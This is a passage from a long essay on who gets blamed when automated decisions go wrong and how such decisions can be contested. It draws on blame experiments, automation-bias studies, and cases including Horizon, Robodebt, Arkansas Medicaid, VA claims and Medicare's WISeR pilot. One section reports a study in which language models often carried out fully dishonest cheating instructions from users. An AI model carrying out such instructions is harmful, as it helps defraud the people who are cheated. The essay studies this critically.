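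The size of the effect varied widely. Humans got about 17 points more blame than machines in the first two studies, and about 11 in the fourth, which presented the story as a realistic newspaper article. The fifth study used the same kind of article with 2,000 people representative of the American population, and the difference fell to 2.6 points. Awad and colleagues emphasise that most demographic groups blamed the human more, and they warn that juries may go too easy on car manufacturers. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but a 2.6-point gap in the best sample is weak support for a warning about juries.

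The comparison between the driver and the caseworker is also imperfect. A driver supervising a car can see the pedestrian and turn the wheel, while the caseworker could see only a result and a button. Anyone who blamed him as much as the driver would be ignoring an excuse the driver didn't have.

### What the machine seems to know

People's views of a machine's mind affect how much they blame it. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, 513 people read about "Jarvis", described as an employee, a company or a robot, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Their judgments of how wrong the action was depended a good deal on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, but did not differ significantly between the three descriptions.

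Kneer and Stuart ran a follow-up with 347 people, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), in which Jarvis was always a robot but its mental abilities varied. Every version knew that there was a 20 percent chance of polluting the water. The simplest had concepts such as potatoes and dollars but not pollution or human health. A more sophisticated version had those concepts too, could converse, and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most sophisticated also had something like emotions. People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, but adding emotions made no further difference. This suggests that most people do not share Carissa Véliz's view that a moral agent must be able to feel, although it is not evidence about whether she is right.

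Kneer and Stuart conclude that people blame a company less when it uses a more sophisticated robot. Participants did think the company acted less wrongly in that case, but the drop in blame narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

Even if the drop was real, it may not mean that people were excusing the company. They were rating the company for putting this robot in charge of its fields, and it is more careless to leave fertiliser to a robot with no concept of human health than to one that has such a concept. By the same reasoning, people could fairly blame the benefits agency more for using a crude matching rule than for using a system that could recognise weak evidence.

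### Why the results conflict

The bail experiments found that people blamed machines and humans about equally, while the car studies found that people blamed the machine less than the human when both were at fault. *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (Hong, Wang and Lanz, 2020) found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers. These results need not contradict each other, because each accident in that study involved either a human driver or an AI, while in the shared cars people could compare the machine with a human who had also failed.

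Studies also differ in whether participants rate each party separately or divide a fixed amount of blame. Suppose people rate the agency's blame at 80 out of 100 and the program's at 40, so the agency has two-thirds of the total. If the agency gives the program a human name and the program's rating rises to 60, the agency's share falls to 57 percent, although nobody blames the agency any less.

Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study in which AI systems did things like attach racist labels to photographs. Some participants learned the AI's name, age, height and hobby. People tended to blame the AI more when they thought it had a more human-like mind, and they blamed the company less when they had to distribute blame. The second result could be partly arithmetic, because when people divide a fixed total, more blame for the AI leaves less for the company.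 When people rated each driver of a shared car separately, the two ratings added up to about 130, so they did not treat blame as having a fixed total. The people who wanted to punish machines also held the manufacturers, supervisors and others involved responsible.

People's answers also depend on the wording of the question and the setting. *People may punish not blame robots* (2021) tested reactions to a robot that admitted doing wrong. In two online studies, participants watched a video and were more willing to punish the robot than to blame it. In a laboratory study, participants wanted to do neither. Asking only about punishment could therefore give a misleading impression of whether people think the robot is at fault.

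Almost all of these studies use invented stories. Awad and colleagues note that people's answers about hypothetical cases differ from real life mainly when they predict their own behaviour, and less clearly when they judge others. But participants learn from the stories exactly who did what and who knew about the risk, while the woman knows only that her payment has stopped. She might blame whoever signs the letter because she has never heard of the vendor.

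### Does it pay to delegate to a machine?

People who judge a machine in a story have nothing at stake, and their judgments do not show whether people can escape punishment by using a machine. In 2017 a rival's bankruptcy left Lufthansa with less competition on German routes, and Lufthansa's fares rose sharply. The airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of the German competition authority replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms".

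In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating a task to a machine. Their 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles for money. Each then chose whether another person's bonus would depend on the chooser's own answers or a substitute's. For 76 people the substitute was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm that made as many errors as the participants did. For each possible choice and result, the person whose bonus was at stake set an amount, up to 4 euros, to add to or deduct from the chooser's pay. The table shows the average additions, in euros.

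| Substitute and result | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, success | 2.03 | 2.09 | 0.07 |
| Human, failure | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Algorithm, success | 2.38 | 2.70 | 0.32 |
| Algorithm, failure | 0.85 | 1.30 | 0.44 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). The researchers conclude that people can shift blame for a failure to a machine but not to another person.

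The figures do not really support that conclusion. To show that machines are better than people for this purpose, the 0.44 has to be reliably larger than the 0.10, and the researchers did not test whether it is. A rough calculation from their results suggests that chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. People also paid 0.32 more for delegating to the algorithm when it succeeded, so they may have liked the decision to use it. The experiment is at best weak evidence that machines protect the people who use them.

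Participants did not seem to expect any such protection. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56 percent did, compared with 46 percent of those who could delegate to a person, and this difference was not significant either. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

Delegating a decision to a machine might also change how guilty people feel. Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp studied this with a dictator game, in which players decide how to split money with someone who has no say. According to Feier and colleagues, players who shared the decision with a machine did not feel significantly less responsible or guilty than those who shared it with people. The players paired with a machine made slightly fewer selfish choices, but the difference could have been due to chance.

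A much larger project by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, did find a change in behaviour. It studied people who earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent were honest. Setting a goal let them benefit from a lie without telling or requesting one. This may explain the contrast with the dictator game, where players still had to choose how much to take.

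Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. People did not always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines were far more likely to carry out a fully dishonest instruction. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones may refuse more often. The result about goals does not depend on whether the model refuses, because the person never has to give a dishonest instruction.

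A benefits agency could end up stopping payments to people who are entitled to them, even if nobody intends to cheat them. A manager would probably hesitate to tell caseworkers to do this, but would find it much easier to set a program the goal of reducing spending and not ask how it does so.

### Moral crumple zones

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it in a similar way.

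Awad and colleagues saw signs in two fatal crashes that people blame the driver more than the car when both make mistakes. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that neither the car nor its driver had noticed. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian after both the car and its back-up driver reacted too late. A prosecutor declined to charge Uber, and the press focused on how distracted the driver had been.

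Both drivers could have braked, so these cases do not show people blaming someone who was powerless. The study with a fully automated car is a better test, because the human was only a passenger. When the car failed to swerve, people still gave the passenger an average rating of 32.6 out of 100. They gave a similar rating, 36.3, to the car or its maker when a human driving an ordinary car made the same mistake. Some participants may have been reluctant to give anyone a zero. The ratings suggest that people assign some blame to whoever is present, not that they single out powerless humans.

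People do seem to consider who had control when a story makes that clear. Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved* reports a study in which 164 people divided blame for workplace failures among a worker, a robot and the surroundings. They typically held the worker responsible when the worker was operating the robot, but were quicker to blame a robot that acted autonomously. The caseworker risks being blamed because his approval looks like control to anyone who hasn't seen his screen.

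Elish's worry appears to be the opposite of Helen Nissenbaum's, which is that companies will use the computer as a scapegoat. But an agency could benefit from blaming both the computer and a person. It could tell the press that the program had malfunctioned and tell the woman's tribunal that a caseworker had approved the decision. The agency still wouldn't have explained who designed a process in which his approval made no difference.

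Friedman and others recommended designing computers so that they don't seem like agents, for instance by letting users work on files directly instead of through a program that appears to converse with them. The experiments with human-like AI give some support to this advice. But it would not protect the caseworker, because making the program look more like a tool could lead people to blame whoever seems to be using it. A decision letter that stated what he had been able to check would protect him better.

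### Blame as evidence of what went wrong

Even misdirected blame may contain useful information. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that AI systems cannot be responsible and that blaming them can shield the people who are. They argue that institutions should nevertheless study this blame to find out where a system has failed. They distinguish three kinds of complaint:

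- Ignorance: people say they don't know how the system works. This suggests that the institution has not explained it well enough.
- Diminished control: people say the system overruled them or would not let them intervene. This suggests that the design has taken too much authority away from people.
- Condemnation: people say that what the system did was unacceptable. This suggests a breach of shared values that a technical repair may not put right.

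The woman might complain that "the computer just stopped my money", and the caseworker might say that "it wouldn't let me do anything else". Both would be blaming the program, but the agency could explain the match to her and give him access to the file, which would be more useful than telling them that programs cannot be to blame.

Killoran and Park draw on earlier research for their categories, but they do not test whether the complaints lead investigators to the right cause. A person can say "I don't know how it works" about a system that is badly explained, badly designed or both. The complaints are therefore a reason to investigate, but investigators would still need the program's records.

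Another problem is that some people who are wronged never complain. One example is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American insurer, over an algorithm that allegedly denied care to elderly patients. The families claim that the company knew the algorithm had a 90 percent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made the decisions. At a 1 percent complaint rate, the benefits agency's 30 wrongly stopped payments a year would lead to about one complaint every three years.

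Moral crumple zones, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, make it harder for an agency to learn from complaints. If the few people who complain blame the caseworker, the agency may send him for training and never examine the matching rule. To learn much from whom people blame, the agency would have to contact a random sample of everyone whose payments had stopped, whether or not they complained, and ask the caseworkers what they had been able to check.

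## How does a computer system become impossible to challenge?

Even if the woman takes her complaint to the right official, she may get nowhere, because the official can't tell her how the program reached its result or has no power to change it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned of this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

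Weizenbaum described large programs that many people had patched over the years, until nobody understood the whole. He expected organisations to end up making decisions by rules that none of their staff could state. He also thought the rules would become almost impossible to change, because anyone who altered a program they didn't understand might break something else the organisation relied on.

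The vendor's engineers can read the matching rule, but the agency might still be afraid to change it. If the agency's tax reports and two other departments' records all use the program's results, an engineer who adds an identity check can't be sure what will stop working. Managers may prefer 30 familiar errors a year to an unknown number of new ones.

According to the early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, James Moor gave a different warning in 1979. He expected human responsibility to erode if people handed decisions to a computer without establishing what it was good at and why they wanted it to decide. He thought people should find out case by case how competent a computer is at making a decision and what follows from letting it decide. The only decisions he thought computers should never make were about people's basic goals and values, and the priorities among them.

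The danger Weizenbaum describes comes from programs too complicated to understand, while the one Moor describes can come from a very simple program. In some of the best-documented cases, the calculation was simple, but the legal rules, deadlines and contracts around it made it hard for people to challenge.

### Presuming that the computer works

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most local branches, had to cover any shortfall they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from them and often prosecuted them. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a computer that was not operating properly.

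Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of criminal trials unless there was proof that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section, and its place was taken by a common-law presumption that, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it, a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary".

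A defendant can rebut this presumption with evidence of a fault, but the evidence that Horizon had faults was mostly in error logs that Fujitsu held. A subpostmaster needed the logs to show there might be a fault, but needed some sign of a fault to persuade a court that the logs were relevant. Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued over a shortfall of about £25,000, could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge held that it was up to him to show that his account was wrong. He lost, and an order to pay costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

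It took a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters to establish, in 2019, that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went to legal and funding costs.

The legal presumption that computers are reliable may be less to blame than its critics suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* explains how the presumption can put the burden of proof on the defendant, but its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. Perhaps nobody needed to, because nobody disputed it. But the Post Office also failed to disclose faults that it knew about, and repealing the presumption would not have made it disclose them.

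The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. Its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, said that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded, proposed making the prosecution prove that a system is reliable, with the most scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems, less for semi-automated ones, and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

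In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Under her amendment, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, understood the minister to say that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

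Defenders of the presumption usually argue that trials would become unmanageable if prosecutors had to prove that every phone record and breathalyser was accurate. Chakrabarti's amendment largely addressed this concern by requiring proof only where there was a reasonable challenge. Arbuthnot added that criminal courts still function in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, which requires systems to pass formal tests. The change the minister favours could achieve something similar in criminal trials. But criminal rules would not have helped Castleton, whose case was civil, and they would not help the woman whose benefits tribunal started by assuming that her earnings record was correct.

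### Making the citizen disprove the debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, could create a debt without a judge, whereas the Post Office had to go to court before anyone went to prison. The scheme compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not seem to match and the person did not explain why, the program spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

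Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other 13. He earned $26,000 in the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $100, the program will calculate from this average that he was overpaid $450 each fortnight, and the government will demand 13 × $450, or $5,850. He owes nothing, because he had no earnings while he was on benefit.

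Robodebt lasted mainly because it changed who had to find the evidence. Officials had previously used their legal powers to get payslips from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find them, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier with firms that had since closed. Recipients had no legal power to get these records, and the agency, which did, no longer had to use it. Weizenbaum's worry about incomprehensible programs does not explain why the scheme lasted, because anyone can follow its arithmetic.

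The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million in further compensation.

Some people challenged their debts successfully. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average was not a lawful basis for one recipient's debt. The government did not appeal to the higher division, which published its decisions. The tribunal did not publish rulings like Carney's, so other recipients could not find his reasoning or rely on it, and the scheme continued until the government conceded a case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

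An agency can keep a faulty system going even if everyone has a right of appeal. If the agency quietly concedes the few cases that people contest, no court ever rules on the method. The woman could win her 2,700 while the program went on stopping other people's payments.

### A formula that nobody at the bedside could explain

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get from Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgment to set the hours. Now they filled in a long assessment, and the algorithm used about 60 of its items to sort each person into a category with a fixed number of hours.

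Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the nurse who assessed her could not tell her why. A small change in a few assessment answers could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. In another case, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated. Neither Dobbs nor her nurse could see which answers had affected her hours.

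Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state, and the lawsuit revealed mistakes in the vendor's software. It left out a factor relating to diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The researcher who had designed the algorithm had to work through the calculation by hand to find out what had gone wrong. In 2018 a judge struck down the rule that introduced the system because the state had not given the public adequate notice.

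Researchers had published work on the formula, and other states used versions of it, but no one could explain how it produced a particular person's hours. Dobbs could say that 32 hours were too few but not which step was wrong, and an official who saw the total as the result of a valid formula had little reason to listen.

Arkansas could defend the change by pointing out that nurses' judgments vary and may reflect favouritism, which is a good reason to want consistent assessments. But the software treated everyone with cerebral palsy badly, and the decision no longer drew on the judgment of the nurse, who was best placed to notice the problem.

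### Staff without the time to disagree

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has kept people in charge of disability claims, at least formally. According to FedScoop, a senior VA official told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee". Automated tools gather and summarise evidence for that employee. In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported employees' complaints that an automated tool makes mistakes that can cause benefits to be delayed or denied.

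An older review shows how a mistake can pass through a human decision. In 2021 VA introduced a system that collected blood pressure readings from medical records and put them on a summary sheet for staff. *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) reports that VA's inspector general checked two samples of 30 sheets and found 28 of the 60 deficient, 37 percent of the first sample and 57 percent of the second. The inaccuracies led staff to decide more than a quarter of the 60 claims wrongly. More than half of the deficient sheets therefore led to a wrong decision, although a trained employee had reviewed every one.

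VA has since improved the tool, and the inspector general has approved its progress, according to The War Horse. But a better summary makes people less inclined to open the file, so any remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. VA has also been giving its staff less time to check.

NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) reports that the VA has lost 15 percent of its benefits workforce under the current administration. Employees must spend 80 percent of their working hours on cases, and those who miss their targets can lose their jobs. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, says this pressure gives some of them an incentive to think "AI said it's good" and click "approve".

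One veteran, Paul Rushing, received a denial that cited a doctor's opinion on a question his doctor had never considered. It also mentioned medical problems that had nothing to do with him. He sent in new evidence, and VA denied the claim again within days without assessing that evidence. Nobody has shown that software caused these mistakes, and a hurried employee could have made them by copying from another letter. Either way, Rushing could not get anyone to read what he had sent.

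The people who hear appeals are also short of time. In a survey of lawyers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, 97 percent said new quotas had made errors more likely, and 93 percent said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The local union commissioned the survey during a dispute with VA, so the results may exaggerate the problem, but the incentives they describe are plausible. One lawyer told NOTUS that colleagues now send a case back as soon as they find one mistake and leave any others for someone else.

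VA replies that its accuracy has improved. Its figures show that about 83 percent of claims are free of errors, up from 79 percent in 2024. An official in the inspector general's office says that her auditors find more errors than VA does because VA checks against a limited list. The share of claims that VA denies rose from 35 percent in 2024 to 39 percent in late 2025, but VA may have been receiving weaker claims. These figures do not establish how many decisions are wrong, though they do show that the error count depends on a checklist that VA itself writes.

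Cass (1996), as summarised in the early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, held that an expert who consults a computer is responsible for evaluating its advice critically. A policy that forces the expert to follow the advice can undermine this responsibility, and so can a lack of information about the case. A quota can create both problems, even if nobody orders staff to obey the computer. An employee who has ten minutes for a thousand-page file is free to disagree with the computer's summary but has no time to check whether it is right.

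VA does fully automate decisions on one kind of claim, made by survivors of veterans who died of a service-connected condition. The program can grant these claims but not refuse them, and it passes the rest to an employee. This is a sensible precaution, because a mistaken payment usually harms the claimant less than a mistaken refusal. But the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency, even though the evidence mostly supported the grant.

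Some of these deficiencies were only formatting errors, but others could matter later. The law requires VA to list the findings in a claimant's favour, which bind future decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. If a letter leaves them out, a widow whose payment comes under review years later may not know that VA has already accepted a fact she needs. The VA Office of Inspector General also found that VA reviewed automated decisions against a less rigorous checklist than it used for human decisions, and that VA's plan for Congress had not fully explained that a claim could go from start to finish without human involvement.

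### A contractor between the patient and the decision

Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states on 1 January 2026. Patients there now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private companies review the requests, and Medicare invited them to use AI.

Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a percentage of the savings from requests that do not end in a paid claim. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every denial, companies that score badly on quality earn less, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

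The last safeguard depends on how many patients appeal. Suppose a company earns 200 for each refusal, and one in ten of the patients it wrongly refuses appeals and wins. The company then earns an average of 180 from each wrong refusal, because it keeps the 200 nine times out of ten. To remove the incentive, Medicare would have to take back the 200 and charge a penalty of more than 1,800 for each appeal the company loses. Otherwise, Medicare must rely on the clinicians and the quality scores.

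Patients also need to receive a decision before they can appeal it. In February, Medicare's administrators told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. They told the Arizona contractor, Zyter, that it had sent no letters to patients or providers. In March, they questioned the Washington contractor, Virtix Health, about blank or incomplete letters and about its patterns of denial.

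Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect its clinical reviews, and Genzeon said it had dealt with most causes of its backlog. Hanson points out that the government's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. They also do not show whether AI caused any of the problems. But a patient who receives a blank letter cannot tell whether a clinician, a program or a printing fault caused the delay.

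In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The people who could explain a refusal therefore work for a firm the patient did not choose and cannot vote out. Medicare's officials can answer for hiring the firm, but they may know little about the individual case.

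The public learned of these letters only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them in March. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the group published in September, which contain reports of delays, denials and harm to patients. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October. Officials had started demanding corrections within weeks of the launch, but patients could not have known that. Someone who had waited three weeks for a letter also could not have known that hundreds of others were waiting too.

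### How readily do people follow a machine?

Experiments on automation bias suggest that even experts with time to think often miss a machine's mistakes. These arrangements would matter less if staff noticed those mistakes themselves.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

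| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

Language models have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so such training is at best a partial remedy.

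Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported a larger set of experiments in 2026, in which 1,372 people solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some had access to an AI assistant, which the researchers set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, these people's accuracy was 25 points higher than that of people without the assistant when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results but did not remove the effect.

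The systems in these studies made errors much more often than a good system would. This could make the results too pessimistic, because people were following advice that seldom deserves such trust in real use. It could also make them too optimistic, because a caseworker who sees one false match in a thousand has less reason to stay alert than a doctor who sees one in every two cases.

People may defer to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm any more than the expert. This does not contradict the other studies, which did not compare machines with human advisers. It does suggest that the caseworker would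 not be much more critical of a senior colleague's note than of the program. But a colleague reviews one file at a time, while the program repeats the same mistake in every file that resembles the woman's.

The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also counts relying too little on a machine as automation bias, such as when the Therac-25's operator ignored its error messages out of habit. Telling staff to trust the machine less could therefore replace one kind of error with another.

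### When the program is better than the people

Some systems make better decisions than the people they advise. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing statistical prediction with the judgment of clinicians and other experts. The statistical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4, which is now a very old model, scored about 16 points higher on its own than the doctors without it. The doctors who had its help would probably have done better if they had deferred to it more often.

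According to the early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, John Ladd thought computers were better suited to fast, accurate processing over long periods, and people to situations prone to surprises. He wanted people to remain able to take back control where an error could be disastrous. Arthur Kuflik likewise argued that people should keep some oversight of computers because computers are fallible. Neither view includes guidance for a caseworker who disagrees with a program that is usually right.

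Suppose the program decides 2 percent of cases wrongly, the caseworker would decide 10 percent wrongly on his own, and their errors are independent. If *p* is the program's error rate and *q* is the caseworker's, the chance that the program is right when they disagree is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

With these figures it is about 84 percent. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 cases.

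| | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 882 | 98 |
| Program wrong | 18 | 2 |

There will be 20 errors if the caseworker always defers and 100 if he always follows his own judgment, so deferring is the better of these two policies. But he could also send the 116 cases of disagreement to someone with time to investigate. If that person always found the right answer, only 2 errors would remain.

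The agency gets this benefit only if the caseworker forms his own opinion. If he sees the program's result before he looks at the file, automation bias may lead him to accept the program's error in most of the 18 cases he would otherwise have got right. He also needs evidence that the program did not use, or his errors will not be independent of the program's.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether one person's complaint is justified. The agency could truthfully advertise that the matching program wrongly stops fewer than one payment in a thousand. Suppose the program stops 400 payments a year, 30 of them wrongly. Then 7.5 percent of the people whose payments stop should not have lost them. If 20 of these 30 people complain, along with 20 of the other 370, an official who dismissed all 40 complaints because the program is more than 99.9 percent accurate would be wrong about half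 of them.

The woman might also have a letter from her only employer showing that she left the job before her benefit began. The program cannot read such letters, so nobody took them into account when measuring its accuracy. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that might predict very reliably that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Meehl also thought that experts overrule good formulas too often, for reasons that turn out not to matter.

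The caseworker can therefore reasonably follow an accurate program when his only reason to doubt it is a feeling that the woman seems honest. He should stop deferring when she produces evidence that the program did not have and that is relevant to the question it answered. Deferring is also unreasonable if the agency tested the program on a different group of people or has changed it since the test.

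Some decisions have no independent right answer against which to measure accuracy. Whether the woman earned the money in her record is a matter of fact, but how many hours of care Tammy Dobbs should have had depends partly on how much help a society owes to disabled people and how it should divide a limited budget among them. A formula can apply answers to those questions consistently, but it cannot answer them more accurately than people can. Moor's exception for basic values applies here, and an official who defended the 32 hours by citing the formula's validity would be treating a political choice as a measurement.

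### Would it help to call the program responsible?

Calling a program responsible could make it harder to challenge. People who are responsible for decisions, such as judges and doctors, usually have the authority to make them, and others need a good reason to overrule them. If the agency called its program responsible for decisions, a caseworker who rejected a match would seem to be overruling a colleague, when he should be checking a draft. Ladd noted that using computers for jobs that responsible people used to do already creates the illusion that people have handed over their power to decide.

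It could also draw attention away from people, as Deborah Johnson warned. In Robodebt, those people would have included the officials who chose to average recipients' income and those who let the scheme continue after Carney's ruling.

The opposing argument is that responsible agents have to answer for what they do, whereas people tend not to question an instrument. English courts extended to computers a presumption they had applied to "mechanical instruments" such as clocks and speedometers. They would not have presumed that a Fujitsu engineer's testimony was true. A defence lawyer could have cross-examined the engineer about earlier mistakes, and the jury could have disbelieved him. If the courts had treated Horizon as a witness responsible for its evidence, they might have asked about its record too.

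This is a good argument for treating a computer's output with the same suspicion as testimony, but that does not require holding the computer responsible. Chakrabarti's amendment would have let defendants test computer evidence without giving computers any new status. According to Arbuthnot, the rules in France and Germany already let defendants do this. Even an unreliable witness may fear prosecution for perjury, which gives the court some reason to believe the witness, and the court would not have that reason to believe Horizon.

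Calling the program "responsible" might still affect what staff do, for better or worse, and the benefits agency could test this. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers that the program is responsible for its matches, and tell the other half that the program only checks records. It could then add 100 matches it knew were false to each group's queue, with the evidence in the file, and count how many each group rejected before anyone's payment stopped.

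## What lets people contest a machine's decision?

A caseworker can reasonably follow a program that is usually right, but somebody has to notice when it goes wrong. In *Computers in control*, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik (1999) argued that people may defer to a machine whose decisions are better informed than their own, just as they defer to human experts, but cannot reasonably give up oversight. They must check from time to time that the machine is still doing what they authorised it to do, and be ready to withdraw its authority if it is not.

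His reason is that people make mistakes, and people design the computers meant to prevent mistakes. He thought relying on computers could make the problem worse if people lost touch with the experience the programs were based on. For example, a benefits agency that has not worked out an entitlement by hand for ten years may have nobody left who would recognise a wrong answer.

According to the early Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kuflik distinguished overriding a computer case by case from overriding it through periodic reviews, and used the doctor-patient relationship as a guide to balancing the two. Patients get little benefit from having a doctor if they dispute every prescription, but they take a serious risk if they never ask whether the treatment is working.

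In the benefits case, an official who overrides the match restores the woman's 900 a month but leaves the faulty rule in use. The people whom the program would wrongly match next year need a yearly review, which might lead the agency to replace the rule. But the agency might also find that the error rate is within its threshold and do nothing for the woman, so she still needs someone to override the decision in her case.

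The comparison with doctors is limited because a patient who loses confidence in a doctor can find another one, while the woman never authorised the program and cannot dismiss it. The duty Kuflik describes falls on the agency, and the woman needs some way to make the agency fulfil it.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can put their side of the case, contest the decision and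 demand that a human intervene. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law instead, so a claimant's safeguards would depend on that law.

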